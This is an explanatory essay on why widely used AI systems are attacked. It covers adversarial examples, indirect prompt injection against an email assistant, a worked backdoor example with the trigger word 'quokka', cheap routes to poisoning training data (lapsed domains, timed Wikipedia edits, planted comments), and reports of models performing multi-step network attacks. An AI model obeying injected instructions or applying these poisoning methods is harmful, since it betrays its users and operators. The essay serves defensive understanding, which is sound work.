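# Why widely used AI systems are attacked, and what that means for those who deploy them

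## What it means to attack an AI system

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it produce wrong outputs, stop working or reveal information that its owner meant to keep private. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. Theorists were already working on learning from maliciously corrupted data in the late 1980s, and spam filters became a practical target in the early 2000s. The field has since grown large. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published that March by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 references on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

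A *model* is the trained program that turns an input into an output, such as a label, a score or a text. An *AI system* is the model together with the data, software, tools and people around it. Attackers can break into the servers that host a model as they can any other server. Vassilev and colleagues leave those break-ins to ordinary cybersecurity, and their taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit how models learn from data.

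### How a model learns, and why an attacker can provoke its errors

*Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers (Lohn, 2020), explains that a model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions. During *training*, software uses data to set those numbers. During *deployment*, the finished model is in use and receives inputs from the world.

Take an image classifier. Its training data consist of pictures x, each with a correct label y. Among all the functions f that the model could compute, the training software looks for the one with the smallest total error on those examples:

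f* = argmin over f of Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the correct label. The sum covers only the training examples. Good performance on new pictures depends on the assumption that future inputs will come from the same distribution as past ones, which statisticians call stationarity. This may be close enough to true for holiday photographs. An attacker breaks the assumption by choosing inputs that would rarely occur in ordinary use.

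Lohn gave a common image classifier a photograph of Healy Hall, a turreted building at Georgetown University. The classifier labelled it "castle" with 85.8% confidence, which was reasonable because it had no category for universities. He then ran a program that made many slight changes to the pixels, chosen to push the classifier towards a different answer. The altered photograph looked the same to a human eye, but the classifier labelled it "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence. An operator who relied on the confidence score would have trusted the wrong answer more than the original one.

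Researchers have not fully settled why so small a change is enough. Lohn points to the number of inputs. Every pixel is one, so an attacker has a great many values to alter. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, mainly blames the learned patterns, which he calls brittle. A training set holds stop signs in sun and shade and from many angles, but it cannot include every way of defacing one. Vassilev and colleagues mention a possible explanation from the research literature, that models rely on image features that do not match human perception. These explanations are compatible, and under any of them a classifier can have high average accuracy on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs that someone has picked because it fails on them.

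The other running example is an assistant inside a mail program, which summarises messages and sends replies for its user. It runs on a large language model, which developers train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and then adjust using examples and human ratings. When the user asks for something, the software joins the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the relevant emails into one stream, which the model continues. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of such applications to this design, in which data and instructions share a channel.

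Anyone who can send the user an email can therefore put instructions into the text the model reads, for example to forward certain messages to an outside address. This is *prompt injection*, and it is *indirect* when the instructions sit in an email, file or web page that the model processes on someone else's behalf. Developers train models to give priority to genuine instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes those efforts as laying a distinction between instructions and data over "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two".

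The attacker has to do calculations to attack the classifier but only has to write prose to attack the assistant. In both cases, the output depends on the whole input, and the attacker controls part of it.

### What attackers want and what they know

Security specialists sort attacks by the property that the attacker violates, and the usual three carry over to AI.

Wrong outputs violate a system's *integrity*. Examples include the castle that became a triceratops and a mail assistant that gives its user a false summary because a sender planted instructions in a message. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a separate category called misuse enablement, in which a user gets around the owner's restrictions on the system. For the operator, this is still a wrong output, because the system produces something it was configured to refuse. The user is the attacker in a misuse attack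 but often the victim in an indirect prompt injection.

Loss of service is a violation of *availability*. An injected instruction can give the assistant a long, pointless task or forbid it to use its search function. Enough errors can also make a system unusable. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the messages used to train the SpamBayes filter could make it discard so much legitimate mail that users would switch it off.

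An attack violates *privacy*, or confidentiality, when it leaks information about the model, its training data, or any documents the system can open. Lohn gives the example of a company that trains a diagnostic model on patients' records and then deletes them. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data than about similar new ones, so an outsider who already has one patient's details can submit them and infer from an unusually confident answer that the patient was in the data set. *Extraction* is the broader practice of using a model's answers to copy the model or recover its training data.

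Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it. Lohn's attack was white-box because he had an exact copy of the classifier. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, as any customer of an online service can. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and treat white-box attacks mainly as a way to test against the worst case. Many real attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker may know the model's general design but not its parameters.

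Keeping a model's workings secret does not fully protect it, because attacks often *transfer*, meaning that an attack built on one model works on another. Lohn reports that the doctored photograph would probably fool other classifiers whose workings he did not know, though getting them to label it "triceratops" would be harder. An attacker needs to know less about a model to cause some error than to cause a specific one.

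### The line between training and deployment

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks on both predictive and generative models by the stage at which they occur. During training, an attacker may control some of the data, labels, parameters or code. This allows *poisoning*, which means corrupting the training so that the finished model misbehaves. After deployment, the attacker normally cannot reach the parameters and works through inputs and outputs instead. Attacks at this stage include *evasion*, which means altering an input so that the model misjudges it, as well as prompt injection and extraction.

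The division predates the systems that now make it important. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) drew it when the typical targets were spam filters and programs that watch networks for intruders. The paper called an attack *causative* if it alters training by influencing the training data, and *exploratory* if it leaves training alone and uses other means, such as probing the model, to discover information. It also placed attacks on a scale from targeted (get this particular intrusion past the detector) to indiscriminate (get any intrusion past it).

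Their table of attacks covered only integrity and availability, but in the discussion they noted that the boundary a classifier draws between "normal" and "intrusion" might reveal confidential facts about its training data. Later versions of the scheme, such as the one in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), also list privacy violations.

An organisation that deploys AI has to worry about two groups of people: those who have access to the data, code or model before deployment, and those who can send the system an input afterwards or leave one where the system will pick it up. Generative AI complicates this because one company may gather the data and train the model while another builds the application. A firm that installs a mail assistant usually had no part in training the model, but it inherits the effects of any tampering that took place then.

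Some attacks span both training and deployment. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so the attacker typically has to act once during training and again after deployment. The distinction between the two stages is even less clear for systems that keep learning while in use, since every input is potential training data.

Barreno and colleagues worked out a small example of this. Their detector accepts any event that falls within a fixed distance, R, of the average of its training data, and it retrains on the events it has accepted. An attacker wants it to accept something well outside that circle. The attacker submits events at the edge of the circle, on the side facing the goal. The detector accepts them, the average shifts towards the goal, the circle moves with it, and the attacker repeats the step. If the detector began with N legitimate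 examples and the attacker wants to move the centre by D times the radius, the number of planted events M must satisfy

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

Moving the centre by one radius therefore takes at least 1.7 planted events for every original example, and moving it by two radii takes at least 6.4. The attack works, but the number of events needed grows exponentially with distance. In this deliberately crude model, the attacker controls all the new data. An attacker whose events were mixed with honest traffic would presumably need more of them.

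### Software bugs and learned weaknesses

A programmer who finds an ordinary bug can usually identify the lines of code responsible, rewrite them and send out a patch. The attack on the mail assistant resembles SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which the attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address, and the database executes it. Programmers can fix this with parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from the data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's specialist, who doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete fix, because inside the model there is only a sequence of tokens.

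The classifier also has no faulty line of code to fix. When it labelled Healy Hall a triceratops, its code did the arithmetic exactly as the programmers intended. The error came from the combined effect of a very large number of parameters, each of which also helps it label other pictures correctly. A developer can retrain the model on the doctored photograph with the correct label, but other doctored photographs can still fool it, and Lohn observes that retraining costs more than finding a new attack. He compares these weaknesses to hardware flaws, which are hard to fix once the product has shipped.

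Comiter goes further and attributes the attacks to "inherent limitations in the underlying AI algorithms that currently cannot be fixed", though elsewhere he allows that researchers may one day find a technical solution to some of the problems. His diagnosis that the algorithms themselves are to blame goes beyond the observation that, in 2019, none of the leading methods produced a model immune to attack. It rests largely on his argument about finite data and unlimited alterations. That argument makes it plausible that every model has gaps, but it does not establish that an attacker can always find one without excessive effort or expense, which is what an organisation deploying a model needs to know.

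Vassilev and colleagues offer partial support for the word "inherent". They report that widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that cryptographers can give for some of their methods, and that mathematicians have begun to prove limits on what certain defences can achieve. But the lack of a security proof does not prove that an algorithm is insecure, so "inherent" is best treated as a hypothesis and tested against the record of attempted repairs.

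The contrast with ordinary security is less sharp than Comiter's summary suggests. He himself notes that a conventional break-in can give an attacker the data set or the model, which makes an attack on the AI easier to build. Good conventional security therefore removes some of the attacker's options, although it leaves the model's learned weakness in place.

### Three claims of different strength

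People who say that any AI system in wide use will be attacked may mean any of three things:

1. Somebody will probe every widely used AI system, that is, send it inputs or study a copy of it to learn where it fails.
2. Some of those probes will succeed.
3. The successes will do serious harm.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The claim about probing concerns human behaviour, so the evidence for it comes from operators' logs, incident records and what attackers stand to gain. Writers in the field often take this claim for granted. In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) open by stating that efforts to attack learning algorithms grow with the algorithms' everyday use, but offer no measurement. The word "every" also makes the claim harder to support. Lohn remarks that there may be relatively little incentive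 to corrupt a film recommendation system. An operator's failure to notice probing is weak evidence that none occurred, since detecting these attacks is itself an unsolved problem.

The claim about success concerns the systems. A laboratory attack shows that success is possible under the conditions of the experiment, which often include white-box knowledge. Success in the field also depends on the attacker's access and persistence. The claim about probing bears on this one because more attempts make at least one success more likely. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of working and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, and that would normally raise the figure.

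Whether an attack on a model causes harm depends on the rest of the system. Lohn gives the example of a sticker that makes a car's vision model mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The model has failed, but the car may still stop if its radar or laser detects crossing traffic, or if its software expects a stop sign at intersections. Testing the vision model alone therefore cannot show whether the attack would hurt anyone.

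Vassilev and colleagues report one case with evidence of all three sorts. Several US states used ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition, to check claims for unemployment benefit. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. That figure is evidence of probing, but it doesn't show how many attempts worked. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud scheme. His case is evidence of one success and gives a sum of money, but it isn't enough to work out the success rate or the total loss.

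## Why wide use makes a system worth attacking

Whether people probe an AI system depends on what they expect to gain for the effort. Security researchers were studying this decision well before today's AI systems existed, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary software. It applies reasonably well to AI because the reasoning is about the attacker's budget and depends little on the kind of flaw the attacker uses.

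### The attacker's return

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a deliberately simple formula for what an attack is worth to a criminal who wants money:

value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw. The profit per exploit is what the attacker earns from each victim, minus the expense of turning access into money. The attacker pays only once to find a flaw in a program and learn to use it, so that cost stays fixed while the takings grow with the number of people affected.

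The numbers in this table are invented, and they assume that the attacker clears $0.50 on each user and reaches all of them.

| | Users | Takings | One-off cost | Value | Users needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large target | 10,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $200,000 | $4,800,000 | 400,000 |
| Small target | 10,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | −$15,000 | 40,000 |
| Small target, cheaper attack | 10,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | 2,000 |

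In the second row, the small target costs a tenth as much to break into as the large one but has a thousandth of the users, so the attacker loses money. Carlini and colleagues think real costs roughly follow this pattern. An application with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, because fewer people have tested it, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper. The attacker has to learn how the program works before looking for flaws, and that takes about as long whether it has a thousand users or a million.

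This result depends heavily on the assumption that the attack reaches everyone. If it reached only 1% of the large target's users, it would earn $50,000 and the attacker would lose $150,000. Wide use raises the maximum an attack can earn, but doesn't guarantee that the attacker will get close to it.

### When a smaller target becomes the better one

An attacker with limited time will choose the most profitable target, so a system that would yield a positive return may still not be attacked. For years, people who wrote malware (malicious software) targeted Windows and mostly left Apple's Macs alone. O'Donnell (2008), then at the security company Cloudmark, used game theory to work out when that would change.

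He assumed that every computer is worth the same to an attacker, that all PC users run antivirus software and that no Mac users do. Let f be the share of computers that are PCs, v the value of a compromised machine, and p the fraction of attacks that the PCs' defences stop. Malware for PCs then brings in (1 − p)fv, and malware for Macs brings in (1 − f)v. The two are equal when f = 1/(2 − p), so Macs become the better target once their share of all computers exceeds

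(1 − p) / (2 − p)

O'Donnell set p at 0.8. An April 2012 article carried by MacSurfer gives his equation with that value and solves it to get a PC share of 5/6, which leaves 1/6, or 16.7%, for Macs. This matches the "1/6th of the market" that SecurityBrief UK quotes from O'Donnell.

The threshold falls as the PCs' defences improve, because an attacker who fails more often against PCs has more reason to try Macs. If those defences stopped nothing, Macs would need half the market before attackers preferred them. At p = 0.9 the threshold is 9.1% (Computerwoche reports that O'Donnell gave about 6% for this case, which doesn't follow from the equation), and at p = 0.93 it is 6.5%.

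In early 2012 a malicious program called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs. The MacSurfer article and Rik Farrow (2012), in *Musings*, both put the Macs' share at about 11% at the time. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* gives roughly 7% worldwide and a little over 10% in the United States. All of these figures are below the 16.7% threshold. O'Donnell attributed the early attack to antivirus software having become more effective than he had assumed. In a test that March, antivirus products detected between 93.1% and 99.7% of malware samples. The MacSurfer article uses the lower figure, rounded to 93%, to calculate the revised threshold of 6.5%.

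This explanation is a bit too generous to the model. With the best product's 99.7%, the same equation gives a threshold of 0.3%, which Macs had almost certainly passed many years before. A formula that gives anything from 0.3% to 16.7%, depending on which antivirus test one believes, didn't really predict the date. O'Donnell called the model oversimplified and said it leaves out the cost of switching targets. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that this cost was considerable. Attackers had built up tools, skills and black markets around Windows, and a newcomer to Mac malware had to do without most of them.

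The history does support the more general idea that flaws alone don't bring attackers. Securelist, antivirus company Kaspersky's research site, notes that a 2007 project called the "Month of Apple Bugs" had already shown Apple's software to be full of exploitable flaws. Widespread cybercrime against Macs began only around 2011, as their market share rose. Kaspersky's rival F-Secure thought at the time that market share was only part of the explanation. It attributed the surge to criminals who were using Google's image search to spread Mac malware, and expected the boom to end once Google fixed the problem. But the following year Flashback spread through a flaw in Java. By 2021 an Apple executive called the level of Mac malware unacceptable, according to Slashdot's *Craig Federighi Says the Mac Has An 'Unacceptable' Malware Problem*, though he was defending the iPhone's tighter controls and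 had a reason to make the Mac look bad.

O'Donnell's model is uncomfortable for anyone deploying an AI system because it makes the risk of attack depend partly on other people's defences. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leading mail assistant blocks 90% of planted instructions and a small competitor blocks none. If the two products' users are equally valuable, the competitor becomes the better target at 9.1% of the market. This can happen because the leader improved its defences, even if the competitor's operator changed nothing.

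If both products have defences, the popular one can be much safer and still attract all the attackers. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) gives an example in which Windows has 85% of the market, Macs have 4%, and the Macs' defences stop 80% of attacks. Attackers do better targeting Windows unless its defences stop more than 99%. Arce also models users who respond to security by switching platforms. In that model's equilibrium, the ratio of the two platforms' market shares equals the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities, so to keep four times its rival's share, the leader must be one-sixteenth as vulnerable.

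This result looks wrong when applied to actual market shares. Arce gives Windows 91% of the PC market in 2016 and Macs 7.5%, a ratio of about 12 to 1, which would make Windows almost 150 times less vulnerable than the Mac. People evidently choose computers mostly for reasons other than security. The same is probably true of AI products, so an operator shouldn't count on users leaving a vulnerable system fast enough to make it a less attractive target.

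### One flaw in many places

Popularity can also make each successful attack worse. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made this argument about Microsoft, whose Windows system then accounted for 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States. The paper called this a monoculture, like a farm that grows a single crop. Worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next) such as Nimda and Slammer had hit millions of Windows machines. A worm that could infect one computer could probably infect the next, because nearly all of them had the same flaws.

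Geer and colleagues distinguish this kind of cascade from the random faults that engineers usually plan for. A spare machine helps when the first one breaks down, but a worm can infect both if they run the same software. They recommended using several kinds of operating system so that no single attack could reach everything. The trade association that published the report had long campaigned against Microsoft's market power, although it maintained that the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

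Schneier, one of those authors, later listed three weaknesses in the argument in *Software Monoculture* (December 2010). First, computers that run the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, and the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, since an organisation with two systems needs experts in both. Third, two operating systems are hardly better than one, because they give attackers two ways in and fall far short of the millions of different genomes that make up biological diversity.

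Monoculture raises the number of possible victims in Carlini and colleagues' formula, but local differences reduce the actual number, sometimes by a factor of a hundred.

Geer later worried about shared components. *OpenSSL*, by the Slashdot contributor chicksdaddy, presents that encryption library, which is built into many otherwise unrelated products, as the new example of the problem. Large language models look like another. A law firm's internal assistant may have fifty users and run on the same model as a product with fifty million. An attacker who has learned on the popular product how to make the model follow planted instructions has already done most of the one-off work of attacking the law firm, so the firm would be wrong to think of its system as obscure. Some attacks also transfer between different models.

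But Schneier's first weakness applies here too. The law firm's assistant may have different filters, standing instructions and file access, so an attack that works on one product may fail on the other or gain the attacker nothing useful.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most people who use popular systems come to no harm, even though those systems are so rewarding to attack. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, starts from this puzzle. The security saying that a system is only as strong as its weakest link fairly describes one determined attacker facing one target. When an attacker goes after millions of people at once, the attack has to be profitable on average across all of them.

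One example is a password based on a dog's name. An attacker who knew the name could occasionally get into a bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth, so nobody builds a business on it, and many people with terrible passwords are left alone.

Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, puts the condition formally. If G is the gain from an attack and C its cost, a criminal who is in it for the money needs

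E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, including the failures. C covers everything the attacker spends, from choosing victims to getting the money out. Herley adds that there can't be a persistent attacker for everyone. Even if there were two million cybercriminals, the two billion people then online would have outnumbered them a thousand to one.

Some attacks scale, which for Herley means that doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. Others need new work for every target, so their cost grows in proportion. An email with planted instructions for a mail assistant scales like spam, at least if the same wording works on everyone. A sticker that makes an AI system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign doesn't scale, because somebody has to put one on each sign. But a scalable attack that reaches millions is hard to hide, and it alerts both defenders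 and other criminals who would like a share of the proceeds.

An attacker who can't afford to target everyone has to guess who is worth the effort, and this turns out to be surprisingly difficult. Let d be the fraction of people whom it would pay to attack and T the fraction of attempts that must succeed for the attacker to break even. Herley shows that, when d is small, the attacker needs a method of selection for which

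(true positive rate) / (false positive rate) ≥ T / d

If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attempt in 20 must succeed, the attacker's method of choosing targets needs a true positive rate (the share of worthwhile targets it picks out) at least 500 times its false positive rate (the share of worthless targets it picks out). Herley gives a ratio of about 14.5 for mammograms, which doctors have had decades to improve. The attacker also needs a large collection of past victims to learn how to recognise good new ones.

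Attackers also have to collect the money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need accomplices to forward the money in a way that can't be reversed. Herley thinks the shortage of accomplices limited password theft more than any shortage of passwords did. Even a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

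This last part of the argument is the most dated. Herley mentions ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, as one of several possible strategies, and thinks it works best on people without backups. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues described it as one of the most popular ways of making money from a compromised machine. They also say that Bitcoin changed the economics of malware by making illicit payments easier. The condition E{G} > C still holds, but the set of attacks that meet it has changed, so a list of uneconomic attacks can go out of date in a few years.

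The objection most weakens the claim that successful attacks will cause serious harm. An attacker may fool a model but find no way to profit from it, or may profit from only a few of its users. The objection also rules out a careless version of the claim about success, that criminals will eventually use every weakness researchers demonstrate. Many demonstrated attacks would lose money, so attackers with a budget won't carry them out at scale.

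The argument that people attack a system only when it is profitable is a much weaker objection to the claim that somebody will probe every widely used system. It takes only one person to probe a system, and people often have to do so to find out whether an attack would be profitable. The argument also doesn't apply to people who want something other than money.

### Attackers who don't need a mass market

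Carlini and colleagues leave these people out of their calculations but list some of them. Curiosity drove early attacks such as the Morris worm. In 1996, hackers making a political point changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". Companies break into rivals' systems to steal trade secrets, and governments break into systems to gather intelligence or disable an adversary's infrastructure.

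A spy or saboteur may need only one target. O'Donnell acknowledged this limit to his model, noting that a computer controlling Iranian centrifuges is worth far more to an attacker than somebody's grandmother's PC. In 2012, while people were still arguing about whether Macs had enough users to interest criminals, Farrow described a program called SabPub that was already spying on Mac users. Its operators sent selected people emails designed to get them to install it.

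*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that an attacker who puts effort into each victim reaches far fewer people than a spammer does, and so must choose victims worth much more than average. Wealth and fame are so concentrated that this excludes nearly everyone. According to the paper, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. But if an organisation's AI system serves two hundred diplomats or bond traders, the size of its user base is a poor guide to the risk.

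Herley also points out that an attacker who wants to embarrass someone needs only to get in and take a few screenshots. Such an attacker can skip the expensive step of turning access into money, which stops many criminals.

Curious people tend to prefer famous targets. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf*, an article on an Apple news site, says that the Mac's reputation for security made it more attractive to hackers who wanted prestige, and that researchers won large cash prizes for breaking into it at the annual Pwn2Own contest. Most of these researchers reported what they found to Apple and kept quiet until it was fixed, so they did users little harm. A well-known AI model presumably attracts similar people. Their attempts support the claim that wide use leads to more probing as much as criminals' attempts do. They are only weak evidence that wide use leads to more harm, and may even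 be evidence against it, because their reports let the developer fix flaws.

For many AI systems, the most important motive for attack is the wish to avoid detection. Spam filters, fraud detectors and face recognition systems exist to stop people from doing something, and those people have a reason to fool them from the day they are switched on. The man in New Jersey who wore wigs to get past ID.me's face recognition checks wanted unemployment money. He would have had the same reason to fool the system if only one state had used it.

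The profit per exploit in the formula then becomes whatever the person gains by getting past the system, and the "number affected" becomes the number of times they can do it. If a bank builds its own fraud detector and shares it with nobody, any fraudster among its customers could still attack it. Wide use adds to the problem because a trick that works at one bank will also work at others that use the same detector.

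### What happens when attacks become cheap

In the table of invented numbers, the small target became profitable to attack when the cost of an attack fell from $20,000 to $1,000. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will have a similar effect on attacks against real software, by doing work that used to take a skilled person's time.

The researchers tested the idea on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Hardly anyone looks for flaws in programs that small, whether to fix or exploit them. The researchers gave each extension's code to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to report any vulnerabilities. The model flagged 54 extensions. When the researchers checked these by hand, they found that 19 of the flaws were real, three of them serious. One of the serious flaws was in an extension that used an AI service to describe images for its users. The extension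 treated the description as safe, so a specially made image could bring malicious code into the page.

The whole run cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. With fewer than 1,000 users per extension, an attacker would have to make more than 9 cents per user just to pay for the model. That figure leaves out the hours the researchers spent checking 54 reports, 35 of them false alarms, and the work of building an exploit, which the model couldn't do. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such attacks probably weren't profitable at 2025 prices. But they expected prices to fall, and gave the example of GPT-4o mini, which found passwords in a collection of emails more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price.

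Language models may also raise an attacker's profit from each victim. Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for material that a criminal could sell or use for blackmail. Conventional software found slightly more than 300 passwords for $1.50, and nearly a third of its finds were wrong. A language model found over 600 for $60 to $100, with fewer than 5% wrong. A more capable and much more expensive model worked out from one employee's correspondence that he was having an affair.

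This bears directly on Florêncio and Herley's objection. Nobody collects a million dogs' names to guess passwords, because a person would have to look up each one. Software that reads people's messages and social media pages for a few cents apiece could make that attack work at scale, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that models could gather personal details for this purpose. An attack would still have to pay on average, but many attacks that used to be unprofitable might become profitable.

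Cheap automation also weakens the assumption behind O'Donnell's comparison that attackers have to choose between targets. An attacker who can study only one program a month will pick the one with the most users. With software that can work on a thousand programs at once, the same attacker can go after every target that yields more than it costs to attack. Popular systems would still be the most valuable, but unpopular ones would no longer be protected by attackers' preference for popular ones.

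Carlini and colleagues assumed that models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that criminals can tolerate this, because an attacker who fails in one attempt out of ten loses only a tenth of the takings. But they expected little change for the best-protected targets, because of the same weakness.

That expectation now looks doubtful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete without help. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied.

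AISI also ran models against simulated company networks. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack from start to finish. It also quotes AISI as saying that the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks two years earlier. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later tests, Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

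These results don't settle whether models have caught up with experts at finding unknown flaws, because the simulations started after the attacker had gained a foothold in the network and measured how far a model could get from there. They do show that the 2025 assumption is a poor basis for planning in 2026. Because the results concern conventional computer systems, they bear only indirectly on the cost of attacking a model itself by evasion or prompt injection. They bear more directly on the cost of attacking the software around a model, such as the extension that trusted the model's image descriptions.

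Defenders can use the same tools. Checking 200 extensions cost $270, so a developer could have had a first check for $1.35. But someone has to run the check and act on the result, and small products often have nobody to do that. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the developers of the vulnerable extensions about the flaws. Only one replied, and that developer fixed the flaw.

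## Attacks during training

Poisoning is an attractive way to attack popular systems because a single attack can affect every copy of the finished model. The hard part is getting access to the training process. A developer collects data, has people label some of it, and often starts from a base model that another organisation has published. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, and may later retrain it on users' ratings. Different outsiders can interfere at each of these steps.

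### General damage and backdoors

Some poisoning makes a model worse overall, while a backdoor leaves it working normally until an input contains the trigger. A toy example shows why a backdoor needs much less poisoned data than an attack on overall performance.

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 200 invented messages. The filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a message and marks it as spam if the total is above zero. Training picks the weights that minimize the squared error between the totals and their targets, which are +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. An attacker then secretly adds five messages to the training data, each containing a typical spam word and the rare word "quokka" but labeled "legitimate".

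| Words in the message | Number of messages | Label | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 100 | legitimate | −1 |
| prize | 100 | spam | +1 |
| prize, quokka | 5 | legitimate | +1 − 2 = −1 |

The filter fits all 205 messages perfectly by giving "quokka" a weight of −2 and leaving the other two weights unchanged. If the company tests the filter on ordinary mail, none of which contains that word, the scores and accuracy are the same as before the attack. But a spammer can get any "prize" message through by adding "quokka".

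Suppose the attacker leaves out the rare word and labels five extra "prize" messages as legitimate. The 100 correctly labeled examples outweigh them, so the weight of "prize" falls only from 1 to 95/105, or about 0.90, and the filter still catches the spam. The attacker would need more than 100 such messages to reverse this result, and the company would notice at its first test. But no correctly labeled message contains "quokka", so nothing in the training data offsets the backdoor, and adding a million more correctly labeled messages without that word wouldn't weaken it.

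General damage does depend on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) on clean text. The rise, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the corrupted share of the data and C and a are constants fitted to the results. In the simplest theory a equals 2. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, but a well-trained model sits at the bottom of a valley where small moves hardly change the error, so halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter. The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured weren't whole numbers and drifted with the model's size and the length of training. They suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of the useful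 signal. Either way, an attacker who wants to ruin a model needs more poison as the training set grows.

### How poison gets into collected data

Much of the older research assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how one could do so. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and whoever trains a model downloads the images afterwards, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put up different images.

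At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, by spending $60 a year on lapsed domains that had hosted some of them. That share is about 40,000 images. Researchers bought a few lapsed domains for each dataset they studied, served no images, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in a private copy of LAION-400M, which changed the trained model's label for a chosen image 60% of the time.

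"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes how an attacker could use Wikipedia to plant malicious text in training data. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia takes on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently, even after volunteers remove it from the site.

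Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains to poison two of the datasets, and found none. This is weak evidence of safety, but it suggests that a low price alone isn't enough to attract attackers.

Six of the ten datasets in the original study now include cryptographic hashes, as the researchers advised. These are short fingerprints computed from each file that show whether a picture has changed since the curator collected it. Three large datasets released after the paper lacked them. Two older face datasets include hashes, but almost none of the third-party download programs check them. People who alter their own online photographs to protect themselves from face recognition rely on the same lack of checking.

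For language models, the attacker can simply post a comment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would survive as far as a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and multiplied three measured rates:

0.034 (pages with comments) × 0.719 (comments that survive text extraction) × 0.055 (pages that pass the filters) ≈ 0.0013

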